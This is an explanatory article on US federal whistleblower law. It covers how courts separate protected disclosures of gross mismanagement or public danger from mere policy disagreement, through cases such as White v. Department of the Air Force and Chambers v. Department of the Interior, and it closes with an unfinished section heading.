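# Gross mismanagement and policy disagreement in whistleblower law

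## What federal whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers who report wrongdoing. The main such law for the US federal civil service is the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 (WPA), which bars agencies from retaliating against employees for certain reports, known as protected disclosures. Many reports clearly allege wrongdoing rather than express a difference of opinion, such as a report that an official took bribes or ignored a safety regulation.

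The law is harder to apply when a decision is lawful but the employee thinks it is badly mistaken. Suppose the head of an agency that inspects food plants wants staff for other work, so she uses her authority to cut inspections from once a month to twice a year. A senior inspector writes to her that the agency will no longer be able to catch contamination. She disagrees and makes the cut, and half a year later she moves him to a worse job. Federal law protects him if he exposed gross mismanagement, but not if he only disagreed with a decision that was hers to make. Somebody has to decide which he did, often before anyone knows whether the cut caused harm.

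When judges protect too few disclosures, employees who see a disaster coming keep quiet, but protecting too many gives any employee whose advice a manager rejects a defence against later discipline. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, in *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* (2012), attributed a run of narrow rulings partly to judges' fear that managers could not run a workforce in which ordinary employment disputes turned into whistleblower cases. The committee took this concern seriously but still favoured broad protection, and looked to procedure to weed out frivolous claims.

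### The five categories

The list of protected subjects is in section 2302(b)(8) of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. An official may not punish an employee or job applicant for disclosing information that the person reasonably believes to be evidence of:

- a violation of any law, rule or regulation;
- gross mismanagement;
- spending that amounts to a gross waste of funds;
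- an official's abuse of authority;
- a danger to public health or safety that is both substantial and specific.

Only the first item requires illegality. A manager can grossly waste money or endanger the public without breaking any rule, so a disclosure about a lawful policy can be protected.

The Merit Systems Protection Board (the Board), the agency that decides federal employees' retaliation claims, has defined the vaguer terms. A gross waste of funds is spending that is more than debatable and far out of proportion to the benefit the government could reasonably expect. An abuse of authority is an arbitrary use of power that injures someone's rights or brings personal gain to the official or the official's favourites. The complaint made by the inspector in the example concerns neither extravagance nor favouritism, so he would have to argue gross mismanagement or danger to the public.

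An employee does not have to be right to be protected. A disinterested observer who knew the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily learn must be able to reasonably conclude that the government's conduct was evidence of one of the five categories the law covers. It generally does not matter whom the employee told. A disclosure to a supervisor counts, and so does one to a newspaper, unless a law specifically prohibits releasing the information or an executive order requires secrecy for defence or foreign affairs. Information of that kind has to go through narrower channels, such as the Special Counsel or an agency's inspector general.

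### From "mismanagement" to "gross mismanagement"

Congress first protected federal whistleblowers in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. That law covered disclosures of "mismanagement" and did not require it to be "gross". According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, the Board reported in 1984 that the law had not changed the number of whistleblowers, and that a growing share of employees who saw wrongdoing kept silent for fear of reprisal. Congress responded by unanimously passing the WPA in 1989.

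The WPA made retaliation much easier to prove, but it also put the word "gross" in front of "mismanagement", so employees could no longer safely report ordinary bad management. The older wording remains a few paragraphs later in the U.S. Code, in the rules about nondisclosure agreements. An agency may not use such an agreement to stop an employee from telling Congress or an inspector general about plain "mismanagement", so on this point the rules cover more than the list of protected disclosures does.

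Congress did not define the new phrase. In *Nafus v. Department of the Army* (1993), the Board defined gross mismanagement as management action or inaction that creates a substantial risk of significant harm to an agency's ability to accomplish its mission. It used the same definition in 1994, and in *Embree v. Department of the Treasury* (1996) it stressed that the term means more than trivial wrongdoing or negligence. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews most Board decisions, repeated the definition in *Kavanagh v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2006).

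Under this definition, a substantial risk is enough, so the employee need not wait for the damage. Inaction also counts, so a manager who lets a known problem grow can be guilty of gross mismanagement, just like one who creates it. But the harm must be to the agency's ability to do its job. The food inspector's case clearly meets this requirement because his agency exists to catch contamination. An employee who foresees harm to outsiders from an agency that is otherwise running smoothly has a weaker claim of gross mismanagement, and may do better under the category of danger to public health or safety.

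The definition alone cannot separate mismanagement from policy. Almost any large reorganisation puts an agency's mission at some risk, and managers may lawfully decide that the risk is worth taking. The Board has therefore also held that merely debatable decisions do not qualify. The Federal Circuit later turned this idea into the stricter non-debatable standard of *White v. Department of the Air Force*.

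*Kavanagh* is an easy example. Anastasia Kavanagh, an accounting technician at the Department of Defense, wrote numerous memoranda in 1982 and 1983 suggesting better management procedures. She later alleged that the department had retaliated by placing her in an "International Security Net". An administrative judge called the subjects of her memoranda debatable management decisions, and the Federal Circuit agreed that she had disclosed nothing the law protects, because her proposals for improving internal procedure did not identify any management action that threatened the department's mission. She would have lost anyway, since the alleged reprisal came before the WPA took effect. The decision is not binding precedent, and it gives little help with an employee who, like the inspector, predicts that the mission will fail.

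### Two examples from 1978

The Senate report on the 1978 bill gives two examples that judges later quoted when they had to distinguish protected disclosures from general criticism. The law would not protect an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency is not doing enough to protect the environment, but it would protect a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate.

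Both employees are talking about safety, and the first may well be right, but their claims differ in what a listener can check. The engineer names a component and a defect, and anyone who knows reactors can work out what happens if the cooling fails. The environmental employee objects to a level of effort, and whether that effort is "enough" depends on how much money the agency has and what else it must spend that money on. Officials answer to the President and Congress for such judgments.

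The senators offered the pair of examples to explain why a danger must be both "substantial" and "specific", so strictly it illustrates the fifth category, not gross mismanagement. It also doesn't address the harder case in which the commission knew about the weak cooling system, weighed the cost of replacing it and lawfully chose to accept the risk. The engineer would then be both reporting a specific danger and disagreeing with a policy.

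### How a claim proceeds

An employee who believes an agency has retaliated normally begins with the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates such complaints and can seek a remedy on the employee's behalf. If the office closes the matter, or 120 days pass without the office promising to act, the employee can file their own appeal with the Board. A fired employee can usually go straight to the Board, and a union member may have a grievance procedure instead. Kavanagh complained to the Special Counsel in January 2004, heard in July that the office had ended its inquiry, and appealed to the Board in August.

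Before the Board holds a hearing, an employee must make nonfrivolous allegations that she made a protected disclosure and that it contributed to a personnel action. Kavanagh did not meet this requirement, so the judge dismissed her appeal for lack of jurisdiction. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs had this filter, among others, in mind when it argued that broad protection would not overwhelm the system. The requirement also means that a judge can classify a complaint as mere policy disagreement before hearing any witnesses.

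An employee who passes this stage must then prove both points by a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. The term "personnel action" is broad, covering dismissals, transfers, poor evaluations, lost pay and even orders to undergo psychiatric testing, as well as threats of such actions. The link between disclosure and action is fairly easy to prove. The disclosure need only have been a contributing factor, and the employee can show this by proving that the official knew of the disclosure and acted soon enough afterwards that a reasonable person could connect the two.

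The agency then bears a heavier burden than the employee did. It must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action had the employee said nothing. Under *Carr v. Social Security Administration*, a 1999 Federal Circuit decision, judges consider how strong the agency's reasons were, how much motive the officials had to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who had made no disclosure. If the agency fails, the Board can order it to undo the action and pay compensation.

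The causation rules favor employees, so the main dispute is over the earlier question of whether the disclosure is protected at all. If the food inspector's letter expressed only a policy disagreement, he loses under the WPA even if his superior admits that she moved him because of it. The agency never has to produce its clear and convincing evidence.

The last step for either side is to go to court. An employee has 60 days to seek review of a final Board decision. For years almost every case went to the Federal Circuit, so its reading of the WPA was nearly the only one that mattered. The *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* (the 2012 Act) opened the other federal appeals courts to whistleblowers for a two-year trial, and Congress made the change permanent in 2018. The 2012 Act also added a policy clause, which excludes communications about lawful discretionary policy decisions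 unless the employee reasonably believes they reveal something in one of the five listed categories.

### Whom the WPA covers

The WPA covers most civilian employees of the executive branch and applicants for their jobs. It also covers employees of government corporations and, since 2012, airport security staff. It excludes the Government Accountability Office. It also excludes the Federal Bureau of Investigation, the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies, for which Congress has made separate arrangements.

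The statute also does not cover a post that the government has excepted from the competitive service, before the personnel action in question, because of its "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". This exclusion used to matter little to career staff, because political appointees typically held such posts. In January 2025 President Trump revived a plan from his first term to put career posts in this class as well, under the name Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the civil service, issued the final rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), in February 2026. On June 3 the President signed the order that moved the first posts, the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026).

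Congress did not amend the WPA, but fewer people now fall under it. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, puts the first transfer at about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions, well short of OPM's estimate of 50,000. OPM's director said that 97 percent of the positions are at or above the top grade of the government's general pay scale, and many involve some supervision. The list also includes epidemiologists, physicians and health scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who could well discover a danger to public health through their work.

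These employees keep a version of the written protection, but its enforcement is quite different. The President's orders require each agency to ban the same practices by internal rule, and OPM's *Policy Template* for such rules copies the five categories and the disinterested observer test word for word. The employees cannot, however, take a retaliation complaint to the Special Counsel. Under the template, they have 15 business days to complain to their own agency's general counsel, whose office investigates and decides the complaint, and nobody outside the agency reviews the decision. Agencies may choose other procedures, though OPM expects equivalent protection.

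The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued in *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* that the protection will be "merely symbolic" without independent enforcement. Commenters on the draft rule had already raised much the same objection. OPM replied in the final rule that it would monitor agencies and that the President has strong incentives to protect talented staff "as long as these employees do not inhibit Presidential policy administration". That condition offers little assurance to anyone whose disclosure concerns a policy the President wants. The wording that separates gross mismanagement from policy disagreement has not changed, but for these posts the agency under criticism now applies it. Several groups have sued to overturn the rule, and litigation was continuing in late October 2026. That month, *OPM's Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine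 Federal Employees' Constitutional Rights* (Justice Connection, 2026) announced a brief supporting one of the challenges.

The WPA does not cover private-sector employees. An engineer at an AI company who thinks her employer is releasing a model too early cannot bring a WPA claim to the Special Counsel or the Board, even if her complaint closely resembles an allegation of gross mismanagement. If the company holds a federal contract, a separate statute with similar wording may protect what she reports about that contract.

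## White v. Department of the Air Force: a dispute over college standards

The non-debatable standard comes from a dispute over college courses on military bases. John White, a civilian employee, ran the off-duty education programmes at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where outside colleges taught classes under agreements he negotiated. In 1991 the Air Force began developing the Bright Flag Quality Education System, a set of standards for every college teaching on its bases. According to the Federal Circuit's *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), the standards covered faculty qualifications, classroom hours, placement tests in mathematics and English, course evaluations, statistical reporting, compatible computers and library resources.

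From September 1991, the colleges complained to White that the standards were academically unsound, cost too much, created too much paperwork and duplicated the work of the regional bodies that already accredited the colleges. They also objected that the Air Force had written the standards in a hurry, with little notice and no cost-benefit analysis. White passed these complaints on in February 1992, but the Air Force did not act on them.

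Several colleges then asked for a meeting, which took place on May 4. White told the officials there that the standards were too rigid and that some were impossible to meet, and singled out the rules on statistics, computers and libraries. He added that some colleges were threatening to pull out, which would leave lower-ranking airmen with fewer chances to study. He repeated his concerns in private meetings with Air Force officials.

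On June 1 White's supervisor moved him for 120 days to an administrative post one grade lower, at the same pay. According to the Department of Justice's later Supreme Court brief, *White v. Lachance*, the supervisor did this because he had lost confidence in White's ability to carry out and support the new system. The Air Force revised the standards somewhat and put them into force in October 1992 without responding to most of White's concerns. It had dropped them by 1996.

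Nobody disputed why the Air Force had moved White. The case therefore turned almost entirely on whether the law protected what he had said.

### Nine decisions in twelve years

White won five of the nine decisions that followed, but he lost the last two.

| Date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | Administrative judge | Against White, without a hearing |
| 1994 | The Board | For White: the law protects his disclosures |
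| Between 1994 and 1996 | Administrative judge | For White: the Air Force must give him his old job back |
| 1996 | The Board | For White |
| 1998 | The Board | For White, after considering OPM's objections |
| May 1999 | Federal Circuit | Against White, in *Lachance v. White* |
| Between 1999 and 2003 | Administrative judge | For White, after new evidence |
| 2003 | The Board | Against White |
| December 2004 | Federal Circuit | Against White |

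In 1994 the Board found that White knew the programme well and that education officers on other bases shared his worries about it, as did many colleges. The Board held that this made his belief in gross mismanagement reasonable, without examining the standards themselves.

OPM joined the case on the Air Force's side and disputed this reasoning. It argued that a belief is not reasonable just because several people hold it, since all of them may be unreasonable. It also suggested that the colleges were biased, which is plausible because they would have to pay for the libraries and collect the statistics. The Board stood by its decision in 1998, and OPM's director, Janice Lachance, took the matter to court.

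In *Lachance v. White* (1999), the Federal Circuit reversed the Board and set out the disinterested observer test, which is based on what a neutral person with the employee's knowledge could reasonably conclude. Colleagues' opinions may still be relevant, but they are not decisive. When the complaint concerns a written policy, the Board must read the policy and judge for itself what a neutral person could conclude from it.

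The court held that an employee's sincere belief that gross mismanagement occurred is not enough, even if colleagues share it. That runs against the lesson drawn by GovExec's *Legal Briefs*, a column for federal managers, that gross mismanagement "may be in the eye of the beholder". The Department of Justice offered a better comparison when White asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. A judge would not approve a search merely because several police officers shared a suspicion, without asking what it was based on.

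The test is still fairly generous to employees. The observer knows only what the employee knew or could easily have found out, and need only be able to reach the employee's conclusion, even if others could reasonably disagree. The opinion's tone worried whistleblowers more. The court wrote that the WPA "is not a weapon in arguments over policy or a shield for insubordinate conduct", and then made a remark about proof that took years to undo.

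### Irrefragable proof

The court told the Board to start from the presumption that public officers do their duty correctly, fairly, in good faith and within the law. Quoting an earlier case, it said this presumption stands unless there is "irrefragable proof" to the contrary, meaning proof that is impossible to refute. The statute requires only a reasonable belief, but the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs later pointed out that the court's standard, read literally, would require employees to have indisputable proof of bad faith or lawbreaking before the law protected them.

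The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that White had misunderstood the Federal Circuit's decision, which it said did not require him to produce irrefragable proof. It defended the presumption as settled law, but said that it governed whether gross mismanagement had actually occurred and had only some bearing on what an employee could reasonably believe. The Supreme Court did not take the case. When the case returned to the Board, however, the government argued that White did need irrefragable proof.

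The Board rejected the argument in 2003 because the word, taken literally, would require an employee to show that the agency had committed gross mismanagement, when the WPA requires only a reasonable belief that it had. In 2004 the government no longer pressed the point, and the Federal Circuit agreed with the Board that no such requirement exists. Congress confirmed this in the 2012 Act by writing the disinterested observer test into the statute and allowing "substantial evidence" to rebut the presumption. Substantial evidence can be less than a preponderance, so this burden is far lighter than the one the word implied.

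### Risk to the mission, or an error beyond debate?

White had meanwhile won again before an administrative judge. The judge took new evidence and found that in May 1992 there was a substantial risk that colleges would leave the programme, which would have significantly harmed the Air Force's educational mission. That finding closely matches the Board's definition of gross mismanagement.

The Board nevertheless ruled against White. It said that a neutral observer in White's position would have known that the Air Force wanted better teaching and had formed a team to pursue it that included its own education staff and outside experts. The observer might well have thought that the new system had shortcomings. But witnesses on both sides accepted that reasonable people disagreed about the system, so the Board found that White had disclosed only "a debatable management decision regarding a policy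 matter".

The administrative judge had considered only the risk to the mission. The Board also required White to show that the choice was indefensible, and in 2004 the Federal Circuit had to decide whether the Board was right to require this.

### What the court held in 2004

The government argued for a broader rule than the Board had adopted, under which criticism of an agency's policy is never protected unless the policy is unlawful or a gross waste of funds. The Federal Circuit rejected this argument, finding no "blanket exception for policy disputes" in the WPA. A lawful policy can therefore amount to gross mismanagement, and the WPA may protect an employee who says so.

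The court held that a lawful policy can be gross mismanagement only if the employee discloses errors so serious that the agency's mistake "is not debatable among reasonable people". Mere differences of opinion about the best course of action do not count. The judges based this strict standard on the word "gross", which Congress had deliberately added in 1989. The matter must also be significant, a condition that White met.

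The court eased the Merit Systems Protection Board's approach on one point, rejecting its requirement that gross mismanagement include "an element of blatancy". An error can be beyond debate without being blatant, for instance if someone finds it only by comparing two sets of accounts. In a later case about a letter written in July 2006, the Board noted that its own administrative judge had still wrongly used the old phrase.

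The court also asked whether the policy was debatable when the employee spoke, which may be long after the agency adopted it. Many policies start out sensible, or at least arguable, and then survive through inertia or because officials will not admit that they no longer work. The judges said the WPA is designed to protect employees who point out such policies. This could help the food inspector from the earlier example. When his superior first cuts inspections, she can say the staff are needed elsewhere. If contamination then rises steadily for two years and she still keeps the cut, the same objection has a much better chance.

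If the facts available to an employee showed an error beyond debate, the law protects him even if the agency can support its policy with evidence he had no way of getting. Both White and the government had relied on reports written after May 1992, which the court treated as irrelevant except where they reflected information already available at that time. This rule is fair to employees who cannot see their superiors' files, but it also prevents them from using later events to show that they were right.

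White argued that earlier rulings had already established gross mismanagement and left open only whether his belief was reasonable. The court rejected this distinction because judging whether a belief in gross mismanagement is reasonable requires deciding what gross mismanagement is. Under the resulting test, a neutral observer must be able to reasonably conclude that the policy was wrong beyond reasonable debate. This wording leaves some room for a mistaken employee, but the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs later complained that it could be read to require proof of actual misconduct.

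### White's evidence

White had to show that the policy was wrong beyond debate, and the Federal Circuit reviewed only whether substantial evidence supported the Board's finding that the policy was debatable. He offered three kinds of evidence.

White knew of 22 letters of complaint from 13 institutions and said he had heard of more. At least 50 institutions took part in the programme, so the letter writers were about a quarter at most. The court said they might be a minority, and that White had shown a consensus only among "local" colleges. Some of the letters objected to specific problems rather than to the system as a whole. The University of Nevada complained about having to duplicate library resources on a base close to its campus, and the University of Phoenix objected to the cost of evaluation and the overlap with accreditation.

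The silence of the colleges that sent no letter is less damaging to White than it looks, because they may have liked the standards, been indifferent, or been reluctant to annoy a customer. The court did not assume that they approved. It held their silence against White because he had to prove broad agreement and had no evidence of what they thought. This was a demanding requirement, even under a test that considers only what he could readily learn, since an education officer on a single base could hardly have surveyed them all.

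White also pointed out that the Air Force had repeatedly revised the system and eventually abolished it. The court replied that abolition four years later did not show that the system was an obvious mistake in May 1992, and that the wisdom of a programme may be debatable even on the day it ends. This seems right, because agencies also drop programmes when budgets shrink or new people take over. If abolition proved gross mismanagement, managers would have a reason to keep bad programmes going.

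White's best document was a 1995 Air Force report. It concluded that the system's benefits were "insignificant when compared to the workload and cost increase", and that the standards had turned a partnership with the colleges into compliance checking and put the Air Force out of step with academic trends. The colleges had said much the same in 1992. But the court thought the report "hardly" put the error beyond debate, and its author had weakened it by testifying that there was plenty of evidence that reasonable experts could disagree.

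The evidence may not have mattered much. At oral argument the judges asked White's lawyer whether her client would lose if the test was whether the policy was debatable. "Yes, if that were the standard," she answered, and she added that academics and experienced education officers had helped to write the system. The court adopted that standard, and that decided the case. *White* is therefore a good source for what the rule is, but it gives judges little guidance on applying the rule to a close case, because White's own side did not think his was close.

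### Footnote 2: a debatable violation is enough

The non-debatable standard denies protection to reports of debatable mistakes, but the judges noted in a footnote that it "does not, of course, apply to alleged violations of statutes or regulations". The law therefore protects an employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation, even when it is debatable whether the agency broke a rule.

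Suppose that a regulation requires the food agency to inspect plants "regularly". If the inspector could reasonably read the rule as requiring more than two inspections a year, his letter is a protected disclosure, even if lawyers could argue that two are enough. Without the regulation, the same letter about the cut and the contamination protects him only if no reasonable person could defend what his superior did.

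The court did not explain the difference, but an obvious reason is that managers have discretion over policy and none over whether to obey the law. The Board can therefore consider a report of a possible violation without second-guessing a choice that was the managers' to make. In practice, it helps employees to look for a rule that may have been broken. The colleges had told White that the Air Force gave them too little notice and did no cost-benefit analysis. If a regulation had arguably required more notice or such an analysis, he could have relied on the easier test. He had at first alleged both abuse of authority and gross mismanagement, but by 2004 only the gross mismanagement claim remained.

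The footnote mentions only statutes and regulations. The Board later applied the non-debatable standard also to alleged dangers to public safety, in a case that the Federal Circuit sent back in 2008.

### A refund and some bulletin boards

Three months before *White*, another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had rejected an attempt to treat a complaint as a policy disagreement in *Coons v. Secretary of the US Department of the Treasury* (2004). Peter Coons, an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) division chief in charge of about 400 people, alleged that the IRS had demoted him for reporting favours to certain taxpayers, including a large refund that he believed was fraudulent. Staff had processed the refund by hand in highly irregular circumstances. The Board had called this "a normal disagreement between managers over a debatable matter of internal policy".

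The judges held that nobody could reasonably describe it that way. The mission of the IRS is to collect taxes, and a neutral observer would regard a large, improper refund to a wealthy taxpayer as gross mismanagement, gross waste or abuse of authority. They sent the case back for the Board to decide whether the disclosures had caused the demotion. The IRS said it had demoted Coons for visiting sex-related websites on his office computer and lying about it afterwards. The case reached the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, only because Coons had included a discrimination claim.

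In *White* the Federal Circuit cited *Coons* as applying "a similar standard", which is a generous reading. The Ninth Circuit used the disinterested observer test from *Lachance* but never said that an error must be beyond debate. It denied that the refund was a question of policy at all. Coons was reporting a particular transaction that looked dishonest, and no one at the IRS claimed that managers could reasonably disagree about fraudulent refunds.

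Farouk Elkassir, an engineer at the General Services Administration, reported that his supervisor was adding needless layers of review to make their office look busy. He admitted that he knew and understood the supervisor's stated reason, which was to reduce errors, but disagreed with it. In *Elkassir v. General Services Administration* (2007), the Federal Circuit applied *White* and ruled against him, holding that this admission showed he understood the matter to be debatable.

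The decision is not binding precedent, and Elkassir had no lawyer, but the reasoning is still troubling. Under *White*, the question is whether reasonable people could disagree about a policy. A manager can give a bad reason for a policy, so the fact that he gave one does not show that reasonable people could disagree. Elkassir also alleged that the stated reason was not the real one. The result is easier to defend than the reasoning, because an extra check catches some mistakes, the administrative judge had heard both men testify, and a slow review process does not come close to endangering an agency's mission.

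Two years later, Elkassir made another complaint, this time about bulletin boards. The specification called for oak. A quality inspector rejected a shipment because the frames were pine, the vendor insisted that they were oak with a different stain, and the inspector then reported that they were particle board with a laminate. Managers were short of stock and accepted the shipment, and Elkassir's team leader wrote that the specification would be changed to match. Elkassir emailed a director to say that his group had broken the contracting rules and cost the government thousands of dollars, although the whole contract was worth $1,920.52.

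An administrative judge found the email so full of mistakes that nobody could reasonably have relied on it. According to the judge, no one had formally changed the contract, the responsible officer had known what was going on, and the loss could not have reached thousands of dollars. The Federal Circuit reversed in *Elkassir v. General Services Administration* (2009). Elkassir had seen the inspector's messages and the team leader's promise to alter the specification, so he could reasonably conclude that the boards were not oak and that his managers were wrong to accept them. He could have meant losses on future contracts when he mentioned thousands of dollars. The court held that he had made a protected disclosure and returned the case to the Board for the remaining issues.

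The law protected an engineer who was partly wrong about some inexpensive bulletin boards, but not an education officer who criticised a nationwide programme, even though the Air Force later made similar criticisms in its own report. The difference had more to do with the kind of claim than with the scale of the problem. Elkassir's claim was about facts and contracting rules, and an employee can make a reasonable mistake about those without losing protection. White was disputing whether a policy's benefits justified its drawbacks, and in that kind of dispute an employee may not be protected even if he is right or most of the people concerned agree with him.

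### Could any policy fail the test?

There is still a good case for the standard. Congress chose the word "gross", which would mean very little if every contested decision qualified. White's job also illustrates a problem managers face. He was the person at Nellis who would have to make the new system work with the colleges, and he thought it was a bad system, so a supervisor might sensibly want someone else to do it. If the law had protected White's criticism, the Air Force would have had almost no defence, because it openly moved him for the views he had expressed.

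On the other hand, White had not refused an order. He spoke at a meeting the colleges had requested to air their concerns, five months before the standards took effect, when the Air Force could still change them and did. Agencies benefit most from criticism at that stage. But there is little evidence about how a policy will work before it has been tried, so its merits are almost always debatable. The non-debatable standard therefore protects the earliest warnings least, and the passage on inertia helps only employees who object after a policy's results are known.

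White's lawyers raised the more basic objection that every policy is debatable, because somebody must have thought it was a good idea for the agency to adopt it, and so no policy could ever qualify as gross mismanagement. The Federal Circuit answered that "[n]ot every policy-maker is necessarily a reasonable person". An employee has to show broad agreement among reasonable people that the policy was a mistake, but not that everyone thought so when it was adopted or later.

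This answers the objection in principle, but it does little to help an employee who has to prove a case. The court did not say how broad the agreement must be, or how to tell an unreasonable defender of a policy from a reasonable one in the minority. In White's case, the Board and his own lawyer both gave weight to the experts who had helped write the standards. On that approach, an agency that consults a few qualified people before it acts will usually have someone who can testify that the policy was debatable. That may be right, since consulting experts is part of managing well. Still, the only successful disclosure the court discussed was Coons's report of a suspicious refund, which did not concern a policy.

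## Chambers v. Department of the Interior: a policy decision that creates a danger

The colleges in *White* complained about cost, paperwork and libraries, and nobody's safety was at stake. Cases are harder when a lawful policy may get people hurt. The Board faced such a case after Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told a newspaper how a change in her officers' duties was affecting the roads and parks they had left.

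The Park Police, part of the National Park Service in the Department of the Interior, guard the monuments on the National Mall in Washington and patrol smaller parks and several parkways around the city. When Chambers took over the force in February 2002, her superiors already wanted it to change. According to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2006), a study in 2000 had found the monuments vulnerable to a large bomb, and after September 11, 2001 outside experts recommended moving officers there. A House subcommittee endorsed the plan. In August 2003 the department's inspector general wrote that protecting the monuments had to come before all other park concerns. By then Congress had more than doubled the force's budget in four years, and the White House budget office would not seek more until the force controlled its costs and defined its mission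 clearly.

Chambers spoke to a Washington Post reporter on November 20, 2003, and the article appeared on December 2. She said that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four, and that residents were complaining that drug dealers were taking over small parks again. She wanted to expand her force from 620 to perhaps 1,400, and she had asked for $8 million more for the next year. On the day the article appeared, she emailed similar warnings to Deborah Weatherly, who worked for the House subcommittee that handles the department's funding.

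That evening her supervisor, Donald Murphy, told her to give no more interviews without permission. Three days later he put her on leave. He then proposed to fire her on six charges, and the department fired her in July 2004. An administrative judge upheld four of the charges. Charge 2 was for public remarks about security, and charge 3 was for revealing budget deliberations to the reporter. Charges 5 and 6 alleged that she had ignored Murphy's instructions and gone over his head earlier in 2003, in matters unrelated to the interview.

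### The Board applies White to a safety warning

In 2006 the Board upheld the firing by two votes to one. It called the interview "a classic policy disagreement" and applied the non-debatable standard, although Chambers claimed to have disclosed a danger to public safety as well as gross mismanagement. The Board justified extending the standard to dangers in a single sentence of a footnote, saying the *White* analysis was "equally applicable" to them.

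The majority had a better argument than its footnote suggests. Police and public money are limited, so officials make decisions every day that raise the risk to somebody. If warning that a decision raises risk in one place were enough, any official who lost a budget dispute could claim whistleblower protection. The majority therefore protected such a warning only where no reasonable person could defend the tradeoff. After September 11, many reasonable people could defend giving the monuments priority over the parkways.

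Another reason the gross mismanagement claim failed is that it depended on a risk to the agency's mission, and the Board pointed out that Chambers had no power to decide what that mission was. Her superiors wanted the force to do fewer things. On this reasoning, an employee can rarely show that deliberately narrowing an agency's mission endangers that mission, even if the public relied heavily on the duties the agency dropped.

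The majority also distinguished *Braga v. Department of the Army*, a 1992 decision in which the Board had protected a designer of body armour. Braga had reported that soldiers faced far more dangerous mines than those the army had told him to design for, so soldiers relying on the armour could be killed or maimed. According to the majority, Braga could reasonably believe that the officials who sent soldiers into battle would find this risk unacceptable, whereas Chambers's superiors already knew about the thinner patrols and had accepted the consequences.

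Barbara Sapin, the dissenting member, replied that the *Braga* decision contained no information about how carefully the army had studied its standards. She argued that policy lies behind almost every safety problem in government, so an agency could defeat nearly any disclosure of danger by showing that it had thought about the matter first. She noted that *White* drew its strictness from the word "gross", which does not appear in the danger clause. The Board had not required this strictness in 1988, when it protected a librarian who complained that a policy of allowing smoking in the library threatened the staff's health and could start a fire.

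Sapin answered the fear that employees would end up running the agency by arguing that protecting Chambers would not have required the department to move any officers back to the parkway. Her superiors could have kept their plan and defended it in public. The law would only have stopped them from punishing her for describing the plan's effects.

### A separate category

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit agreed with Sapin about the law. Judge Prost wrote that the Board had "improperly blended" two kinds of disclosure. The non-debatable standard from *White* applies to gross mismanagement but not to substantial and specific danger, which Congress listed separately.

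Prost shared much of the Board's concern. A police budget limits how much protection the public gets, and dividing it means balancing one risk against another, which she called "a quintessential management decision". Critics could claim that almost any such decision creates a danger. But she refused to treat every danger from a policing decision as purely a policy matter. Chambers had certainly disagreed with a policy, but she might also have disclosed a resulting danger, and the Board had to examine that possibility under the right test.

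This largely answers the question left open by the Senate's 1978 example of the reactor engineer, whose regulator may have lawfully accepted the risk she reports. After *Chambers*, she is still protected even if she disagrees with that policy, as long as the danger is substantial and specific. Judge Mayer, who dissented in part, agreed that employees may disclose such dangers without fear of reprisal even when "a legitimate policy decision" creates them.

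To decide whether a danger is substantial and specific, Prost set out three factors:

- **Likelihood.** A disclosure should not receive protection if harm could follow only under speculative or improbable conditions.
- **Timing.** Harm that is likely immediately or in the near future counts for much more than harm likely only in the distant future.
- **Nature of the harm.** This means the potential consequences, such as injury or death.

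The likelihood and timing of the harm bear on whether the danger is specific, and the nature of the harm bears on whether the danger is substantial. The court gave no formula for weighing these factors. The hard arguments are usually about likelihood and timing. Seriousness has not been hard to establish where people could be physically hurt. When an employee, Wadhwa, reported security failings at a hospital where patients had threatened medical staff, the Merit Systems Protection Board held that possible bodily injury to staff was serious enough.

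Mayer thought Chambers failed on those points, and he would not have sent the case back. In his view, she had voiced speculative fears about "unnamed, unidentified, hypothetical criminal actors", whereas Braga had described a real threat from mines. That fairly describes her worries about an attack on a monument, but not her remark about the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where drivers were already crashing.

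### Dangers that lie only in the future

Prost relied on the Federal Circuit's *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999) for the idea that a danger must be more than speculative. Richard Herman was the chief psychologist at a federal prison camp on an air force base in Florida. The camp had no room of its own for watching suicidal inmates, but it had an informal agreement to use one at the base hospital. In July 1997 Herman wrote to the associate warden that the camp should either put the agreement in writing or consider creating its own room. The prison service transferred him to another prison that September, and he alleged retaliation.

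Herman lost without a hearing because he had alleged so little. GovExec reported the lesson as "Don't assume that just any kind of whistleblowing is protected". The prison could use the hospital room, and Herman did not say that the room was inadequate or that the terms of the agreement were bad. He objected only that the agreement was informal. By his own account, a danger might arise "if someone 'dropped the ball'". An inmate would have to become suicidal and the arrangement would have to fail at that moment, and he gave no particular reason to expect it to fail.

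The better reading of *Herman* is that an employee must give some reason to think the harm will happen. If the hospital had turned away a suicidal inmate the month before, the employee's case based on the same memorandum would have been much stronger. Prost summarised *Herman* as holding that the law does not protect disclosure of a danger "only potentially arising in the future". Taken literally, that would rule out most useful warnings, and the reactor engineer would not be protected until the cooling system failed. Prost's own factors are less strict, since they include how likely the harm is and how soon it may come, which would be irrelevant if future harm never counted.

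*Herman* also limits the weight of the third factor. Suicide is about as serious as a harm can be, but its seriousness did not make up for the lack of evidence that a suicide was likely to result.

### Two remarks from one interview

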